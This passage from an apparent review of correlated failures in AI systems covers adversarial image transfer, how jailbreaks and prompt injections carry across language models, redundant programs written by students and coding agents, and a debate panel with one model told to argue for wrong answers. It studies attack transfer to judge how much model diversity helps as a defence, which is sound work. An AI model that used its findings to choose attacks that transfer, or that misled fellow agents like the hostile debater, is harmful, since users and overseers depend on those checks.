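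In the other tests, the networks also made the same mistake more often than different ones, but different mistakes never disappeared. In one test, they made up about 20% of outcomes even when the two networks had the same design and starting values, and stronger alterations to the images did not reduce them.

One proposed explanation is that a single altered image can carry fragile patterns of two classes, which two networks weigh differently. In one experiment, images were altered so that one network gave one randomly chosen label and a second network gave another. This worked on over 90% of images in two of the three data sets. New networks trained on these images learned something useful from either set of labels, with one exception that scored 10.2%, about the same as guessing.

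Getting a second network to make a chosen mistake is much harder than getting it to make any mistake. In the experiment with five ImageNet networks, the second network gave the chosen label only 0–4% of the time. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a 2020 survey, cites another large comparison in which chosen mistakes did not transfer between designs. An attacker can cause some mistake by pushing the image out of the correct region, whose boundary is largely the same across networks, but a chosen mistake requires the image to land in one particular region out of 999. In the area that Liu and colleagues mapped around one photograph, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

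Networks often make the same mistake, and in many cases they were already close to making it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks, two of them transformers, and 19,025 photographs that all seven labelled correctly. They collected 289,244 altered images that each fooled a network other than the one it was made against. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the top five guesses for the original photograph. Altered photographs of dogs and their relatives were labelled as another canine 85% of the time.

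If two networks both rank "malamute" just behind "husky" for an image, pushing the image in almost any direction will make both label it "malamute", even if they share no fragile pattern. A high rate of identical mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of shared fragile patterns than it first appears. Many of these failures are also less alarming, because mistaking a husky for a malamute does little harm. Rates from ImageNet may be poor evidence of whether two models would both misread a road sign as something dangerously different.

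### Whether people are fooled too

Networks and people made very different mistakes on sketches and silhouettes, which gives some hope that a human checker would resist these attacks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested 38 people on images crafted to fool ten networks. People saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

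In some trials, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog. They chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance would predict. In other trials, one of the labels was right. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 did worse on altered photographs than on clean ones. To check whether the alterations had simply spoiled the pictures, the experiment included photographs with the same alteration added upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 did worse when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down.

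The attacks had a real but limited effect on people who had little time to look. The same images fooled, between 57% and 89% of the time, two networks that were not used to make them. The alterations were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the animal. A moderator who glances at thousands of pictures an hour may therefore be a less independent check than one who has time to look.

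### What an attacker's search does to the numbers

Attackers keep only the inputs that work, so one who tests against several models can find inputs that fool them all, even if the models' errors are unrelated.

Suppose an altered image has a 20% chance of fooling each of four models, independently. Only 0.16% of images would fool all four, but an attacker who tries 1,000 has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker keeps only those images, all the models are wrong on every image kept, even though their errors are uncorrelated across all the images tried.

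A better test is to try the image on a fifth model that played no part in the search. If the models' errors are independent, an image that has fooled four models still has only a 20% chance of fooling the fifth. Suppose instead that one image in five fools each model 90% of the time and the rest fool each model 2.5% of the time. The average is still 20%, but an image that has fooled four models is almost certainly from the first group, so it has about a 90% chance of fooling the fifth.

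Liu and colleagues made images against four networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen wrong label between 11% and 46% of the time, compared with 0–4% for images made against one network. The images made against four networks had larger alterations, but enlarging the alterations had not helped when images were made against a single network. The search had found weak points that the fifth network shared. Mistakes of any kind transferred almost every time, with the fifth network getting at most 6% of the images right.

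Even this does not show that networks share particular flaws, because some images may be easy to attack. Katzir and Elovici made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digits and tried them on 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. The share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among versions of the same digit, compared with 18 points across all the altered digits. Much of the transfer therefore depended on which digit was altered. This is another form of case difficulty, specific to attacks, so a high transfer rate does not prove excess correlation.

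Attack results are also weak evidence about ordinary cases. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare among natural images, even though there is one very close to almost every natural image. If two models shared a weakness that appeared in one ordinary photograph in a billion, it would add almost nothing to their joint failures in normal use, but an attacker could still exploit it every time.

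Two models can fail together under attack without sharing a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with two simple models that told threes from sevens. Attacks on one transferred to the other more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added to the digits a small artificial mark that only one model could use, both models remained easy to fool, but attacks stopped transferring. An attacker who knew both models could still fool them together by combining the changes that fooled each one in a single image. Choosing models that learn different things therefore protects best against an attacker who has access to only one of them.

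Katzir and Elovici think the danger from transfer is exaggerated, because an attacker cannot tell in advance whether a particular image will fool a particular unseen model. Someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport would not accept even a 20% chance of being caught. Their argument is fair for attackers who have one try and much to lose, but it applies little to an upload filter that allows repeated attempts, because an attacker can keep trying after a thousand failures.

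## Attacks that carry over between language models

An attacker can send the same jailbreak or prompt injection to many language models. Several teams have measured how often an attack that works on one model also works on another, and their results range from under 2% to 90%. Much of the spread depends on how the teams chose the attacks and how easy the first model was to fool.

### Two public competitions

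*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest collection of attacks, which comes from a contest in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules in 44 simulated settings. An agent is a language model that can also act, for instance by placing orders or opening files. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded against 22 models. The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the contest. Ten tries per scenario were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario.

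Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One reusable attack worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on a Cohere model and a Meta model. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, so the two probably don't share a base model, but similar data or safety training could have given them the same weaknesses.

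A later contest dealt only with prompt injections. In most scenarios the agent also had to finish without letting the user notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more:

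| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks on strong models therefore worked widely, while attacks on weak models worked mainly on other weak models. The first row is based on only 44 attacks, so a rate of 44% means about 19 of them worked, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

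An attack that worked once on a model often fails when rerun on that same model, because the model's answers vary between runs. If an attack works in only 60% of reruns on the original model, a 50% success rate on another model means the attack transfers almost completely.

Other features of the test inflate the rates. The rerun set contains only attacks that had already worked at least once. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% of the contest attempts, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5%. Selecting attacks this way raised both rates about fivefold. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, which favours attacks that work on several models, much as an attacker's search does with images. Some attacks were also closely related. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several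 scenarios, and four of the groups each came from one person.

### Nested vulnerabilities

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the selection problem by testing every attack on every model. They gave six models ordinary tasks on copies of popular websites and planted instructions in the pages. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted link or button. GPT-5 did so in 80 of 630 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, but attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

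The lopsided transfer rates alone don't show this. The same attack beat both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in 71 cases. These are 89% of GPT-5's 80 failures and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. When every attack runs on both models, the ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the models' failure rates. If the failures had been unrelated, about 35 attacks would have beaten both models, and the transfer rates would have been 43% and 13%, which is just as lopsided.

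The size of the overlap does support nesting, at 71 cases out of a possible 80. The error correlation between the two models is 0.35, and it could not have exceeded 0.44 given their unequal failure rates. DeepSeek-R1's average of 39.1% also looks less poor when compared with its maximum of 49%, which it would have reached if every attack that beat another model had also beaten DeepSeek-R1.

Vulnerabilities might be nested because each attack has a single strength and each model a single resistance, and an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Attacks that succeed against the best-defended model would then work on nearly all the others, even if the models had nothing specific in common.

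*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that several kinds of jailbreak succeeded more often on a second model than on the one they were made for. This is some evidence that the second model had weaker defences, since a shared flaw would not by itself make it easier to beat than the first.

A low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its resistance. Only 17% of the web attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed before it could do what the attacker wanted. The attacks that did succeed against it worked on the other models 70% of the time on average, about the same as those that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7.

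### Telling strength from a shared flaw

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same unselected set of attacks on every model and estimate each attack's strength and each model's resistance. Any correlation left between two models after accounting for both would be excess correlation, with attack strength taking the place of case difficulty.

The web benchmark's published counts allow a crude version. Its attacks came in two page formats, alternating between tasks, and one format worked far better than the other. It accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5, 113 of 128 against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 191 of 273 against DeepSeek-R1. If each format made up half the cases, the joint failures compare with chance as follows:

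| Pair | Attack beat both | Expected if unrelated | Expected once format is allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 35 | 47 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72 | 16 | 28 |

This one feature explains about a third of the excess for the first pair and a fifth for the second. Also controlling for the website, the task and the style of persuasion would probably explain more. A shared flaw could account only for the rest.

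Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a much fuller version in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small base models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 text mixtures, using a different random seed each time. They then gave each base model the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two models' compliance rates across the prompts, corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt.

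For 1,212 of the prompts, each a combination of one of 91 attacks with one of 300 harmful requests, they also estimated how strong each attack was and how hard each request was to refuse. They removed both effects from every model's results and measured the correlation between what was left:

| What the two models share | Correlation over all jailbreaks | After removing attack strength and request difficulty |
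|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.98 | about 0.95 |
| The same training text, in separate runs | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.37 |

For models from separate runs, the correlation roughly halved to about 0.4, so much of their agreement came from some attacks being strong and some requests being easy to get answered. The models still tended to fail on the same combinations of attack and request, which could reflect a shared flaw or a finer kind of difficulty that the estimates missed.

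Sharing a base model made a surprisingly large difference. Two models built on the same base were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, but repeating the base model's training on identical text produced a model hardly more similar to the original than one trained on different text. The most effective of the 91 attacks on a given model was still the most effective after a new round of safety training in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% after a new run of the original training. These are very small models with the same design and safety data, so the correlation of 0.78 between models that share neither base nor training text is probably higher than it would be between models from different companies. The same models had an average correlation of only 0.64 with a released model of the same size that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on a different mixture of text.

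Repeating an attack also helps avoid misreading transfer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran one automated attack twice against a single unprotected model, and the requests it succeeded on in each run had a correlation of only 0.62. They argue that two safeguards must show a higher correlation than this before it can be attributed to the particular pair. None of the 21 pairs they tested clearly exceeded that level, given the precision of the measurement. How easily the attack succeeded on each request against the unprotected model explained 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and answers.

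### Models that represent text alike

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose a different explanation, that a jailbreak is likely to transfer if it is strong on the first model and the two models represent text in similar ways. A model's representation of a prompt is the long list of numbers it turns the prompt into before it produces an answer.

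One study tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a judge model scored how much harmful help each answer gave, from 0 to 1. For each pair of models, the average score on the first model measured the jailbreak's strength, and the highest of the ten scores on the second model measured its success there.

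To measure similarity, they fed each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models on a prompt is the number of these neighbours they share, divided by the number that appear on either model's list. If they share 50 of their 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the score does not depend on what the models refuse.

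Across all the pairs, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The pattern was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from one developer and have had similar safety training, which could produce the same pattern. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers, using only harmless questions. Similarity rose in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The imitator could not have acquired the shared weakness by copying the other model's responses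 to harmful requests, because its imitation training included none.

This is the best evidence so far that transfer has a cause beyond attack strength, but attack strength could still explain the result. The imitator was also trained on about 5,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. If these made it harder to jailbreak, only stronger jailbreaks would have worked well on it, and those transfer well anyway. Training the same imitator on a third model's answers would show whether similarity to the target is the cause.

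The account is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models. Their developers keep the internal numbers private, so outsiders cannot calculate the similarity between, say, a Claude model and a GPT model.

### Attacks that did not carry over

Some attacks barely transfer to other developers' models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a computer search to produce injections against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. These succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%. The paper attributes this to attacks being specific to a model family. However, the attacks would also fail on the stronger models if those models simply resisted more attacks, whatever their family. A fairer test of the family explanation would use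 an equally weak model from another developer.

Changing the software around a model can also stop an attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), injections that had succeeded against one coding agent worked in 102 of 456 cases (22.4%) on two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Transfer did not rise steadily with the agents' initial vulnerability, which is hard to explain if attacks differ only in strength and agents only in resistance.

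*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for some of the failures. Two models can give identical answers while using different internal coordinates, like two maps of one city with different grids. A text attack enters both models in the same form, so it can work on both. An attack that directly alters the internal numbers works on the second model only if the coordinates happen to line up. If they differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the alteration's effect is √(2/(πH)) of the original, or about 1% for 4,000 dimensions, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

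Two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept pictures. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because, in many such models, an image reaches the language model as internal numbers rather than as text. They made text attacks against two of 16 image-and-text models, and a single attack's success rate on the other 14 ranged from 0 to 100%. They found some sign of higher rates on models containing the same language model.

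Some of the most recent figures come from a payment agent in a simulated bank. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written during a public contest on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Of these, 2,809 came from contest levels where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients. When these were replayed as full conversations, 73 got at least one model to pay someone else. Of the 73, 33 worked on one model, 28 worked on two, and none worked on more than five. Uchibeke's company makes the safeguard that the study recommends, but these counts come from runs without it.

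This collection includes every attack, whether or not it had ever worked, unlike the rerun sets from the two agent competitions. That makes the low rates more realistic and allows a comparison with chance. An attack that beat one model beat another given model about 10% of the time, while the average attack beat a given model about 0.35% of the time. An attack that had worked on one model was therefore more than 25 times as likely as the average attack to work on another. Most of the successes came from one technique that a handful of contestants used. It worked on seven of the 14 models, five from Chinese companies and two from OpenAI, and never on the other seven.

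When an attack that works on one model fails on another, the second model is not necessarily safe, because an attacker can write a new attack for it. In both agent competitions, some of the attacks people tried on each model succeeded.

### Routine requests compared with attacks

If attacks made models' failures more alike, two models should agree more about which attacks work than about which ordinary requests to answer. Chang and colleagues also gave their models harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones, which allows this comparison. Among 12 models trained on the same text, models from separate runs were slightly less alike under attack. Their average correlation was 0.81 on jailbreaks, compared with 0.85 on harmless requests and 0.89 on plainly worded harmful ones.

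The difference is small, and the harmless requests were not typical. Many came from collections of questions that only sound dangerous, which researchers use to find models that refuse too much. The classifier used to detect refusals also missed many refusals to jailbreaks. It estimated average compliance across the 150 models at 53%, compared with 28% in a check against human labels.

The payment study shows a sharper contrast between the models' agreement on permitted actions and their agreement on attacks. At one level of the contest, the agent's instructions allowed documented payments to a single approved address. Of the 1,293 prompts at that level, 809 (63%) led all 14 models to make the permitted payment, compared with about 4% if the models' decisions had been unrelated. The same models were mostly vulnerable to different attacks. The prompts still came from contestants trying to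 steal money, so they are only a rough stand-in for ordinary customers' requests.

Angell and colleagues found that some pairs of models that handle ordinary text differently were still vulnerable to the same strong jailbreaks. A company that picks a second model because its everyday answers differ from the first one's therefore cannot assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the other.

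## Redundant programs and shared bad inputs

Developers built most of the models compared so far separately, without intending them to back each other up. Researchers later counted the models' shared failures. A more direct test is to deliberately build in redundancy and measure whether it works, or to give several models the same bad input and see whether they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

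The best-known test of N-version programming is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same simple missile-defence program without discussing it. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

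Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the flaws that several programs shared. Then all 27 ran on the same million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, or about 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two of them.

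The faults that several programs shared turned up at both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain the overlap. One program failed on 323 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. The second program failed on only 936 cases in total, so we would expect the two to share less than one failure by chance.

Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the same programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed about once in a million cases. Knight and Leveson objected to engineers who assumed independent failures when calculating reliability and then relied on the result in aircraft, where regulators expect no more than one critical failure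 in a billion flying hours.

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and his former students, who argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson point out that the rival experiment at UCLA never tested independence, and that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. A NASA-led project tested independence on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it. In that project, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

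### The inputs that caused it

Some joint failures came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

However, the same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but there were only eight cases where it made more than one of them fail.

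Programs with different mistakes could also fail together. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the faults and found that apparently unrelated errors made programs fail on the same cases. They conclude that some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once, which is close to Eckhardt and Lee's account of shared difficulty. Two programs can therefore pass a check for shared bugs and still fail together.

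Knight and Leveson describe all their test cases as "unusual" events for a radar, because echoes barely change from one scan to the next in normal use. If such an event came every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years. The programs each handled these events well but still failed together far more often than expected by chance. The experiment included no routine cases for comparison.

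### The same job given to coding agents

In 2026 Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, which produced 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case entry test. The last two rows of the table for 1986, and the last one for 2026, are approximate:

| In a million test cases | 27 students, 1986 | 48 agent-written programs, 2026 |
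|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, majority vote of three | 40 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | 1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', though Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. Voting cut the students' failures about 17-fold but the agents' only about threefold. Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the 131 that remained after voting.

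The reason is that many agents made the same mistake. Failures were most common on two of the 15 conditions, both of which depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too big. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. This mistake appeared in every language and in several of the agent tools.

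As a result, voting was nearly all or nothing. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, with a maximum of 419. A group could outvote one flawed program, but not two or three. Writing three programs instead of one brought a modest gain, with 68% of groups free of failures compared with 56% of single programs. The paper nevertheless treats its results as strong support for N-version programming with agents.

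The students may also have been a more varied group than the agents, since each student wrote one program while each model could contribute up to three. Even so, among pairs of programs from different agent tools where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

### Three programs, or five, from twelve models

A single missile problem could be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in five languages. It counted a group of programs as reliable on a problem only if the majority passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five.

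To judge the gain from voting, the study divides it by the gain the same programs would have achieved if their failures had been independent. This ratio was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. When one model wrote all the programs, it was 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language made a little difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

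The independent benchmark assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard, so part of the shortfall is due to some tests being harder than others. Comparing one model with several is more informative because the tests are the same in both cases. Mixing models recovered much more of the possible gain than using one model.

Programs that fail on different tests can still share a flaw. For one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most failed because they used totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were.

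The study's evidence that failures overlap more on extreme inputs is weaker than it first appears. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. For two programs and T tests, the score works out as

score = error correlation × √(T − 1)

so the same correlation gives a higher score when there are more tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. Converted back, the scores correspond to error correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a much smaller rise. The study also set aside three basic tests to screen out broken programs. If those came from the ten ordinary ones, the first figure becomes about 0.83, and the correlation was lower on edge cases than on ordinary ones.

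### Choosing who gets the bad input

When eight models all miss a benchmark question, the reason is unclear. An experimenter can randomly assign bad inputs to the models and compare how often they fail together on the same question under different assignments. The question is equally hard under each assignment, so any consistent difference in joint failure must come from the bad input or from the models sharing it.

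*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) used both approaches. The paper comes from Future Shock, a small website that tracks AI progress, and its only other listed author is called Beacon Bot. The study first compared past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median similarity score between two models was 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018.

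That is weaker evidence than it looks that models fail together mostly because they find the same questions hard. The adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can also absorb flaws that most models share. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten current systems, a small link between models of different families remained after the adjustment (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). The groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to which company made them.

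The study then gave some models the same wrong evidence or instruction and gave others separate ones, while keeping the question and the amount of error the same. When the models had a chance to recover from the error, sharing it had little measurable effect. An older panel of nine systems showed a modest rise in joint failure from shared wrong evidence, with weak statistical support. Results from a newer panel of six systems were compatible with no change, but that panel answered only 100 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

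Severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, multiplying joint failure by 4.3 (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Zinner presents this as a separate way for models to fail together and makes no claim about how often it happens in real use. The multiplier alone doesn't show that errors became more correlated. Suppose two models each err 10% of the time with an error correlation of 0.3. If the conflict raises each model's error rate to 31% and the correlation stays at 0.3, they fail together 4.3 times as often. The result matters to anyone worried about the number of missed cases, but it doesn't settle whether a different second model would have helped.

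### One corruption for all eight, or one each

Zinner's follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), isolates the effect of sharing an error. It gave eight AI systems made-up tasks in arithmetic, satisfying constraints, extracting information and calling software tools. Each task's input contained an error, and the systems had to flag it, identify what it affected, supply the correct version in a set format and give a final answer. Each task had one pool of errors. In one condition all eight systems got the same error from the pool, and in the other each system got its own random draw.

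| 1,677 tasks | Separate draws | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of systems that failed to repair the error | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Tasks on which at least four of the eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Tasks on which all eight failed | 4.6% (77) | 7.0% (117) |

Average accuracy barely changed, and the true change could be zero, but the number of tasks that every system failed rose by half. This is the clearest case so far of joint failure increasing without a rise in each model's error rate. Reporting only average accuracy would have hidden it.

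The rows fit together if some errors are harder to repair than others. Take an invented task with two possible errors, one that defeats 90% of systems and one that defeats 30%. Suppose that eight systems fail independently once they have their errors. Either way, the average failure rate is 60%:

| | Separate draws | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of eight fail | 83% | 60% |
| All eight fail | 1.7% | 21.5% |

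When all eight systems share an error, they all get either the hard one or the easy one, so they tend to fail together or succeed together. When each system's error is drawn separately, a few systems usually get the easy one, and at least one of them is likely to repair it. Shared errors have this effect even if the systems don't influence each other and have no flaw in common. Sharing makes some tasks harder than others for all the systems, and in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, this variation in difficulty makes failures cluster.

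The effect of sharing was far smaller in the real experiment than in the example, and smaller than the effect of what the tasks and systems already had in common. If systems with an average failure rate of 59.2% failed independently, they would all fail on at most 1.5% of tasks. With separate draws, before any sharing, they all failed on 4.6%, about three times as many.

The study did not meet its own criterion for a confirmed result. Its main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and it omitted a check required before data collection, which it would have failed. The comparison of all-eight failures was added after the main analysis, which measured how much failures concentrate on particular tasks. Sharing the error raised this concentration by 13% for repairs, with an interval from 6% to 20%, but the increases for failing to notice the error and for wrong final answers could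 have been chance. A system could also give the right final answer and still count as failing because it did not supply the repair in the required format. The result therefore supports the idea that shared inputs concentrate failures, but it is weak evidence that they make wrong answers much more common in practice.

### A misleading passage in an exam

An input can be bad without containing anything false. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without being asked to explain their reasoning.

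The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by a negligible 0.2 points for the other. Models that reason step by step before answering lost as much accuracy as those that cannot. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points with or without the passage, so it did not reduce the harm the passage caused.

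Each problem appears with and without the passage, so the fall in accuracy cannot come from harder problems. The experiment reports each model's error rate but not whether the models missed the same problems. Higher error rates alone would make joint failure more common. If two models had the average error rate for each version and an error correlation of 0.4 in both, adding the passage would raise the share of problems that both miss from 27% to 39%. To test whether sharing the passage raised joint failure further, the experiment would have needed a condition that gave each model a different irrelevant passage.

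The paper also reports that models rated a problem as easier when it contained the misleading passage, even though they got it wrong more often. A model without a reasoning mode also tended to repeat the same wrong answer each time. Asking it again, or asking models how hard they found the problem, would therefore give false reassurance.

### One hostile member of a panel

When models debate, each one's answer becomes an input for the others, so a hostile model can mislead all the rest. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured this with panels of three models that answered a question, read one another's answers and revised over five rounds. They made a model hostile by instructing it to argue confidently for a particular wrong answer.

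They counted the problems that all the honest members had answered correctly at the start and calculated the share on which at least one of them was wrong by the end:

| Honest models and test | All honest, same model | One hostile | One hostile, and one honest member from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
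| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It reduced the damage in all three settings, although the science panel still did worse than with no hostile member. For the Llama panel, replacing one honest Llama with the outsider cut the share of lost answers by four fifths.

It is less clear that variety was the cause. GPT-OSS is probably much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B, and a stronger model from the same family might have resisted the hostile model just as well. The sets of problems also differ, because GPT-OSS's starting answers helped determine which problems counted. A fair test of variety would replace the honest Llama with a model from another family that is no more accurate.

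The benefit also depends on whether the outsider can be trusted. In Llama panels with no other hostile member, an honest GPT-OSS raised the honest members' final accuracy on hard mathematics from 42% to 71%, while a hostile one lowered it to 22%. Using how often models change their answers for the worse, Nilayam and colleagues calculate that the outsider is worth adding unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds about 98%. Using final accuracy instead, the gain of 29 points and the loss of 20 put that threshold at about 59%. This is still a high threshold for a model picked at random, but an attacker who can choose which member to take over would choose the one the others learn most from.

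## What AI systems did in real emergencies

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, an editor at the magazine WIRED asked four AI chatbots about it. ChatGPT and Perplexity answered that it had not happened, a mistake that Claude and Google's Gemini did not make.

### Two wrong answers about Venezuela

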